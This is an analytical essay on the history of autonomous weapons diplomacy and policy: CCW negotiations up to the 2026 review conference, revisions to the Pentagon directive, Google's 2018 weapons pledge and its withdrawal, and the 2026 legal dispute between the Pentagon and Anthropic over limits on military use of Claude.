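Some opponents of autonomous weapons wanted the campaign against them to argue from human dignity. They held that letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurately the machine shoots. Mark Gubrud had pointed out in 2012 that technical progress cannot defeat this argument. It also avoids the American claim that using a technology that protects civilians is more ethical than refraining. But if machines became more accurate than people, campaigners would have to say that a government should accept more civilian deaths to keep people making the decisions, which few governments would find easy to defend. Critics can also ask why a shell fired at a map reference respects its victims' dignity any better.

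They also wanted campaigners to ask for a duty of human control instead of a ban. Such a duty suits a weapon that is hard to define, because what it requires can vary with the situation. Sauer later gave the example of a frigate at sea, which might remain under human control while its defences briefly fire at missiles on their own. In a city, a person would need to decide on every shell fired by a tank with an AI-enabled gun. The duty was probably their best suggestion, although it would not have won over the United States, which objected to the word "control".

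Finally, they proposed majority voting in the CCW, arguing that consensus there is a tradition that the convention doesn't strictly require. They thought leaving the CCW would be premature because the campaign had too few supporters and no government willing to lead, as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. But the states using the veto would have had to let the others abolish it, and the expert group's 2018 mandate explicitly required consensus. Even if a vote had succeeded, the new protocol would have bound only the states that chose to accept it, much like the Mine Ban Treaty but inside the UN system.

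### How the campaign answered

The campaign had already defended a complete ban. Human Rights Watch had argued that a ban is clearer and easier to enforce than partial restrictions and does more to make a weapon shameful. Under regulation, it argued, governments could acquire the weapons and would then be tempted to break the rules. This was the lesson of the cluster munitions campaign, whose members had spent years showing that supposedly safer types were not safe.

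But the campaign had begun to change before Rosert and Sauer's article came out. In late 2019 it published the main elements of a treaty, which included a positive obligation to keep human control. The same month Moyes criticised NGOs for saying that machines would be unable to apply the rule on proportionality, arguing that the rule binds people, not machines. By 2021 the campaign was recommending that states ban weapons that nobody could use with meaningful human control and regulate the use of others.

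The campaign kept open the option of leaving Geneva. In 2019 it said that if CCW members refused to authorize negotiations, states should move them elsewhere, perhaps to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Charli Carpenter, who had studied the campaign's beginnings, defended its patience after the 2021 conference in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* in World Politics Review. She argued that campaigners use the CCW to meet sympathetic diplomats, hear the opposing arguments and recruit enough states for a separate treaty. On this view, the CCW's failure helps them. Her argument explains why campaigners went to Geneva, but not why no government was willing to host a conference after eight years there. She put the delay down partly to the pandemic, which had reduced informal contact between diplomats and campaigners, and partly to disputes among activists about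 what was wrong with the weapons.

### Public opinion

Campaigners also appealed to public opinion, partly to support a legal argument. The Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, invokes "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. If most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the clause already counts against these weapons. In November 2019 the campaign publicized a European poll in which 73% of respondents favoured a ban.

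In two survey experiments published in 2016, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm such views were by varying the circumstances he described to American respondents. They were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to support using them when this would protect American troops. Polls that ask about the weapons without context therefore probably overstate how much opposition would remain in a war or an arms race. His results do not prove that the public would support the weapons in such a case, because respondents were reacting to descriptions of war rather than to a real one.

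In 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter studied whether science fiction contributed to opposition to autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed, but reminding respondents of such films weakened this correlation. The correlation doesn't show that the films changed anyone's mind, and the effect of the reminders suggests that the campaign gained little by evoking the films.

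### Rules made by use

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that armed forces, as well as diplomats, make norms on autonomous weapons. When armed forces design, test and use weapons that do more of the targeting themselves, they establish what counts as an appropriate role for people. Others then come to treat that role as normal, without any government openly deciding that it should be.

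The American paper of 2018 fits this description well. In it, the United States cited the Phalanx and other defences already in service to show that little human involvement can be "appropriate", and explained that a working group had studied the Pentagon's past use of autonomy before the Pentagon issued its 2012 directive. If Bode and Huelss are right, leaving existing weapons out of the talks was a mistake. According to Sauer, some governments had tried to do so early on by calling their missile defences "automatic" rather than "autonomous", although engineers recognize no clear boundary between the two.

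Practice can also create restraint. The developer of a South Korean sentry gun said that the first version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make mistakes. So armies won't necessarily accept less human control over time, but a treaty drafted after ten years of use would have to deal with habits they had already formed.

### 2021: the code of conduct and the veto

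Governments that did not want a treaty offered several weaker texts during these years:

- **A political declaration,** which France and Germany proposed as a possible step towards a code of conduct.
- **A compendium of existing law,** Portugal's idea in 2019. Its model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which explains how the law applies to private military companies.
- **Better legal reviews of new weapons,** with states sharing their methods, as Argentina and others suggested.
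- **A code of conduct,** which the United States promoted energetically in 2021.

The American proposal was a change from 2018, when the United States had argued that new international standards were impractical because technology would soon make them obsolete. In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules for the first time. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the arguments for a treaty were gaining momentum that year. The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that American diplomats wanted an alternative to offer in place of a treaty.

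Many delegations now supported a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They seemed to agree on prohibiting weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though this would add little to existing law. The Red Cross also wanted to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether limits on targeting were legally workable.

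The expert group met for twenty days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare for the CCW's review conference in December. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States said the draft declaration went too far. Russia opposed both proposals and wanted only to renew the old mandate. On the last day delegates removed almost all the substance from the report and turned the declaration into a chair's summary, which carries less weight.

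Accounts differ about which countries obstructed the new mandate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) named the United States, Britain, India and Russia, while The Japan Times named Japan and the United States. Bruun, who followed the sessions in detail, reports that many delegations considered Russia the main obstacle. In InDepthNews' *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, the director of Reaching Critical Will described how the Russian delegation kept repeating "our position has not changed" on the conference's last day, until others gave up one passage after another. Russia probably did the most to block the mandate, but the United States and India also opposed a stronger text, and Russia's refusal to compromise meant they did not have to block it alone.

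The conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and Norway, complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". Article 36 wrote during the conference that its outcome mattered less than building a clear majority for negotiations. Carpenter predicted that governments would next discuss a treaty somewhere other than Geneva, but the experts met there again in 2022.

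The veto prevented a binding rule in these years, and the voluntary texts contributed little to that outcome. The United States and Russia could stop a treaty by objecting, and no government had offered to lead negotiations elsewhere, as Canada had for landmines and Norway had for cluster munitions, so the voluntary principles were mild. By the end of 2021, the campaign had persuaded most governments to talk about human control.

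## Autonomous weapons policy and diplomacy, 2022 to 2026

On 25 January 2023 the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons and kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Three weeks later the United States presented a political declaration on military AI for other governments to endorse. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee then passed a resolution on autonomous weapons four years in a row, while the CCW's experts drafted a text that could become the basis of a treaty. By the end of 2026 the United States was voting against those resolutions, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and the CCW had agreed to write an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

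### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

The timing of the 2023 revision was largely administrative, because the 2012 directive had reached its ten-year limit. Officials had already reissued it in 2017 without changing its substance, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023 they also wanted outsiders to understand the policy. Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments had tested public opinion on these weapons, was by then running the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. He said people outside the department thought it was building killer robots "in the basement". So officials in 2023 had their critics in mind as readers, which is hard to establish for 2012.

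| | November 2012 | January 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same words |
| Senior reviewers | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman; one of the under secretaries changes between the two stages |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip the review | Those protecting crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack, if they do not target people | The same, plus those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, all against equipment only |
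| Limits on an attack | It must end within the time the commander intended | It must also stay within the intended area and other limits |
| Semi-autonomous aircraft that loses its link | It must not pick new targets | No separate rule; a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption |
| Modified weapons | Less specific rules | A new review if the software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially |
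| Urgent waiver | Everything except the legal review | Everything in the review, including its legal check |
| AI | No separate standard | Must follow the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 |

Most of these changes make the rules more precise. Reviewers must now also check, before development starts, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Even without a rule on lost links, developers need senior approval for a drone designed to keep hunting for targets after it loses contact, because that is an autonomous mode.

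The rules loosened most clearly for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. In 2012 a supervised weapon could skip the review if it was protecting people from a sudden or massed attack. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that protect drones and robot boats, and it does not require such an attack in their case. More weapons will qualify as the armed forces buy more uncrewed vehicles.

The Department of Defense also broadened the waiver by dropping the exception that kept the legal review from being waived. Human Rights Watch did not mention this change in its critique. Another part of the directive still requires the armed services to conduct a legal review of any weapon they buy, so the change probably has little practical effect, but the earlier, stricter wording was better.

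Human Rights Watch objected that officials had deleted several references to "control" from the directive, a word American diplomats had opposed in the Geneva talks. The 2012 text, for example, required designs that minimized failures leading to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to drop it. The substance mostly survived, since designers must still guard against outsiders interfering with a weapon, and a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets. But the deletions brought the directive into line with the American position in the talks.

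Some of the organization's other complaints are weaker. It feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only attacks on the wrong target and left out other accidental harm, but the rest of the definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. It also correctly pointed out that "sufficient confidence" appears six times where the old directive used "ensure", although the chapter on testing still uses "ensure". The official attributed another change, from "shall" to "will", to the department's style guide.

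Human Rights Watch's main criticism was that the directive still prohibited nothing. Most of its complaints from 2013 still applied, and no policy covered the police or border guards. By then more than 70 countries regarded a treaty as necessary, so Human Rights Watch thought the policy had been a useful first step in 2012 but was now at odds with the views of other governments.

No weapon is publicly known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that none had been required to, and the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion that year. When campaigners asked again at the briefing in January 2023, the official declined to discuss individual weapons. The department does not announce reviews, so one could have taken place since 2019 without becoming public. The directive requires officials to record each decision that a weapon is exempt,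 but not to publish the record.

### A declaration outside the CCW

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The declaration covers weapons and also software that suggests targets or plans supplies. Governments that endorse it agree that they should keep their military AI lawful, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Much of this came from the Pentagon. For instance, the requirement that a system have "explicit, well-defined uses" is also in the five principles that the 2023 directive reproduces.

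The first version of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, released in February 2023, included a call for governments to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed that November omitted this call. Nearly sixty governments had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but Russia and China had not.

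American officials described the declaration as a complement to the CCW talks. That was reasonable, because the talks covered only lethal autonomous weapons, and most military AI falls outside that category. Governments that endorsed the declaration could also keep asking for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed it and were later among the leaders of the push for a binding protocol.

Campaigners suspected that the US declaration was meant as a substitute for a treaty. The American proposal for a code of conduct within the CCW had won little support in 2021. The declaration took much the same idea to a setting where Russia could not veto it, much as Canada and Norway had done with the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Washington could then cite the declaration in reply to complaints of inaction.

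The two explanations are compatible. American diplomats probably hoped that a voluntary text would make a treaty seem less urgent, but there is little sign that this worked, since support for a treaty kept growing. The declaration's value as a restraint depends on governments wanting to follow it. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a new non-binding statement at a later summit in the same series.

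### Votes at the General Assembly

Austria and other governments took the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly in 2023. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, includes every UN member and decides by majority. The figures below are the committee's votes because its 2026 vote is the latest that can be compared with earlier years.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought | United States |
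| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all members | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW's experts finish their text with a view to negotiations | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Against |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by 152 to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. Russia voted against every time. India opposed the first resolution but was not among the opponents in 2026, which were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

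These totals overstate support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution called for an "instrument", a word that covers both a binding protocol and a set of guidelines, which is partly why 163 governments could agree on it. Three weeks later at the CCW, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding text or were open to it.

The change in the American vote is more informative than the totals. The resolutions became more demanding, but the 2025 one asked only that the experts complete work the United States had agreed to in 2023, and the main change since then was the new administration.

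The Assembly could open treaty negotiations itself, as it did in 2016 when it voted to start the talks that produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons the next year. No nuclear power could stop those talks. On autonomous weapons, its members have so far used their majority to urge the CCW to act. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross asked for a treaty by the end of 2026, without insisting on a particular forum.

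### The experts' text

In November 2023, CCW members gave their expert group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair circulated a draft and then a revised version after each session, so diplomats called it the rolling text. The draft combined prohibitions with regulations, the two-tier structure that many delegations had favoured since 2021.

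Support for negotiating on this draft grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was a sufficient basis for talks. In one week in March 2026, the number of supporting countries rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, the women's peace organization that runs Reaching Critical Will. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

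At the final session of the autonomous weapons talks, which began at the end of August, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something more like guidelines because it thought the existing laws of war already provided a framework, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed. It had formally approached at least six countries for support. One diplomat thought this showed that it was trying to reach a consensus. That may be right, since a government that wanted no text could have just objected.

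The last day's bargaining happened in private. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary by China's state news agency of an investigation in the Washington Post, describes a meeting with the UN's cameras off and the campaigners out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. They removed requirements that:

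- autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably
- governments take ethical considerations into account
- a person review the military targets an AI system identifies before an attack.

Turkey also stated for the record that it did not want the report to restrict legitimate research and industry, or to require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline, and the experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September.

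Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect the progress the group had made. Campaigners had a tactical reason to call it sufficient, because calling the text worthless would have helped governments that thought it was too early to negotiate. They may also have been right, since delegations can restore missing clauses during negotiations. But under the same consensus rule, the governments that removed those clauses could remove them again.

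### Did the Pentagon drop human judgment?

Two of the three deleted requirements resemble the Pentagon's own rules. Under the 2023 directive, testing must give confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated", and the department's AI principles include reliability. The third is stricter than American policy, because the directive has never required a person to review each target of an autonomous weapon. American diplomats had defended the directive in Geneva as a model in 2018, but in 2026 they were trying to keep parts of it out of an international text while the Pentagon was under orders to rewrite it.

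On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo setting out a new military AI strategy, the first sign of a change in US domestic policy. Human Rights Watch wrote that the memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The memo directed officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in contracts with AI suppliers, which led to the department's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

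The directive is not a statute, so such a board could in principle waive parts of it for a particular project. That would weaken the human-judgment standard without abolishing it. A secretary of defense can also overrule a directive that a deputy signed, so Human Rights Watch's reading was plausible.

The human-judgment requirement probably survived on paper through the summer of 2026, in a form that officials could waive more easily than before. In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. According to Xinhua's summary, the Washington Post described the human-judgment provisions as part of the policy under revision. Trump would have had less reason to order the update if the January memo had already removed those provisions. The 90 days ran out in September, and the administration had not published a new version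 by late that month.

If the rewritten directive omits the requirement for human judgment, campaigners will lose one of their oldest arguments with the United States. For a decade they could ask American officials what that standard meant and hold them to it. Without it, campaigners will find it harder to embarrass the government with its own policy.

### Five days in November

States had two proposed timetables to consider when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots supported the one-year deadline and told states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol.

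In August, ICRC (2026) argued that governments should act early on autonomous weapons, as they had on blinding lasers, which Protocol IV banned "before their use became widespread". This careful wording leaves open whether Iraq had used lasers in the 1980s. The analogy was weaker than it had been in 2015, because a protocol would now have to restrict weapons that armies were learning to rely on. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds that are making automated warfare seem normal.

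The first obstacle was procedural. The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observer organizations, including the European Union, speak. Russia's objections to observers had already forced the CCW's annual meeting to proceed informally in November 2024, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday of the conference.

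Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted the shorter deadline. Løvold followed what then happened to the wording:

| When | What the draft mandate contained |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
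| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By 2:00 the majority had already conceded the main point, since an instrument with prohibitions could still be voluntary. Russia objected even to that. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, and other delegates suspected a bargaining tactic. The conference ended just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian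 report.

The United States and Russia wanted different things, and Løvold thinks both got what they sought. The United States was willing to have an international text as long as it was voluntary. Russia resisted almost any commitment, argued that existing law was enough, and insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. As in 2021, Russia's refusal to change its position on the last night meant that the United States did not have to be the one that held out.

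Most European governments took the opposite position. Three belonged to the group of seven, and Norway had called at the UN for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with modern threats.

China's position is less clear. For some years it has proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines these as weapons that, among other features, nobody can switch off and that can develop beyond what their makers expected, which few armies would want. China abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions from 2023 to 2025 and was not among the five opponents in 2026. It has thus avoided blame for blocking a treaty without making any commitment that would limit what it builds.

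### A step forward?

The new mandate gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write its instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist reported that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It also asked for "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, which it had not used in its proposals a decade earlier.

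The Swiss had an interest in the conference looking successful, but they had a point. In 2021 the experts' task was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 it was to formulate the elements of an instrument. Now it is to write the instrument itself. But each step took years and left open whether the rules should be legally binding. The ICRC's assessment more accurately describes what governments have agreed to do, which is to postpone that decision.

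The new mandate resembles the weak one on cluster munitions that John Borrie warned diplomats against in 2006. Norway responded to that earlier mandate by starting a separate process. Løvold concluded in 2026 that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, but he did not name a government ready to host the talks.

There appear to be enough states for such a process. Under the two-thirds rule of the Ottawa Process, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties could have settled a disputed point. The campaign counted 98 states, although some would probably drop out of a separate process. In August, Stop Killer Robots had reminded states that they had a procedural option if consensus failed. The majority made concessions until there was a consensus, so states did not have to decide whether to use that option. Using it would probably have split the supporters, since some governments value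 a forum that includes Russia and the United States more than a treaty without them.

American policy loosened while pressure for a treaty was rising. The economists' model of self-regulation can account for this, though it may seem to predict the opposite, because the model depends on the chance that a binding rule will actually be adopted. The veto kept that chance close to zero in the CCW, however many states asked for negotiations, and no states were negotiating a treaty elsewhere. The Biden administration's directive and declaration were therefore not needed to stop a treaty, and the next administration could abandon them without making one more likely. The United States has not yet faced the situation Britain faced at Dublin in 2008, when other governments were about to adopt a ban with or without it.

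## Company promises, and whether voluntary restraint delays law

AI companies publish rules on what customers may do with their products, and customers accept those rules when they sign a contract. A company can therefore limit how an army uses AI even when the government has set no such limit. Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons and withdrew the promise in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, and the government tried to exclude it from all defence work.

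### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the machine learning, and most of its employees found out in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel the project and publish a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and on 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles.

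The cause of this document is much clearer than the cause of the Pentagon's 2012 directive. The staff asked for a written policy in April, and the company produced one in June.

They got less than they had asked for. Google promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai said the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Like the 1995 laser protocol, the pledge defined what it banned largely by purpose. Software that labels trucks in drone video has many purposes, so Google could arguably have taken on another Maven without breaking the pledge.

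The pledge also covered only Google. In May, the roboticists' committee that had helped start the campaign against autonomous weapons had published an open letter from academics asking Google to support a ban on those weapons as well. Pichai's principles did not mention a ban.

The promise probably cost Google some business. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the main reason. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

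On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change in a blog post by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development. Hassabis had personally signed a public pledge in July 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, but does not rule out weapons.

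Google's pledge had lasted almost six years and eight months, longer than four of the five American landmine policies that presidents have replaced since 1998. But employees had forced the company to make the pledge, and by 2025 they had less power. In April 2024 Google dismissed about fifty people after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Competitors were also moving towards military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on it from its usage policy in January 2024. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its own staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

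### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

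That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Unlike the surveillance argument, the reliability argument loses force as models improve, a weakness Mark Gubrud also saw in the 2012 case against killer robots.

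In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

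Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

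The Pentagon had already found a replacement in OpenAI, which swiftly signed a deal accepting "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, but "any lawful use" does restrict the Pentagon very little on autonomous weapons, because no treaty or American statute specifically prohibits them and the department can rewrite its own directive. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore relies on the general laws of war and on whatever policy the Pentagon has at the time.

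### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its appeal brief, and the company sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions under challenge | The orders of 27 February, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 procurement law |
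| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the 2010-law designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the government acted unlawfully | 25 September: the Pentagon acted lawfully, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | The government had appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized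 it in the press.

The majority in Washington was more deferential. It held that the department had "ample support" for judging continued use of Claude a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is true, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude, so it is a poor reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

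The government's better argument was about military command. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer under attack can't wait for a company to return a call, which is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But it does not justify forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic. Judge Lin drew a similar line, accepting that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

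Anthropic warned in its petition for a rehearing that the Washington ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

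### What a private limit can do

A company can refuse to sell, or sell on conditions that exist only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectors either, but its members at least report to each other and meet every year.

Nor can one company keep a capability from a government that has other suppliers. Suppose five companies could do the work, and each would refuse with a probability of 80%, whatever the others did. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chance is probably lower, because each refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies. By contrast, other governments copied the American export moratorium on landmines because they gave up little by doing so and it made them look good.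 A company that copied Anthropic would have lost a large customer and risked the same punishment.

Anthropic's refusal did have some effects. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, and the government still wanted the company's best work. In April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. A supplier can insist on more when its product is better and harder to replace.

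The dispute also forced officials to say openly that they would accept no limits beyond the law, which gave campaigners a new statement to quote. Within days Human Rights Watch urged the governments meeting in Geneva to push back by strengthening their draft rules on autonomous weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, some of whose predecessors had protested against Maven, filed briefs supporting Anthropic and its limits, even though it was a competitor.

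Google was responding to its staff and Anthropic was resisting a government that wanted fewer restrictions, so neither was trying to head off a law. By the inequality set out at the start, neither would have gained much by trying, because the chance of a binding rule on autonomous weapons was close to zero. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how firms' reasons for restraint depend on whether a regulator is active. Firms restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott when there is no active regulator, and activists benefit. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to prevent regulation, while activists use boycotts to make it more likely. Google in 2018 fits the first case fairly well, with its employees acting as the boycotters.

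### Does a promise reduce the demand for law?

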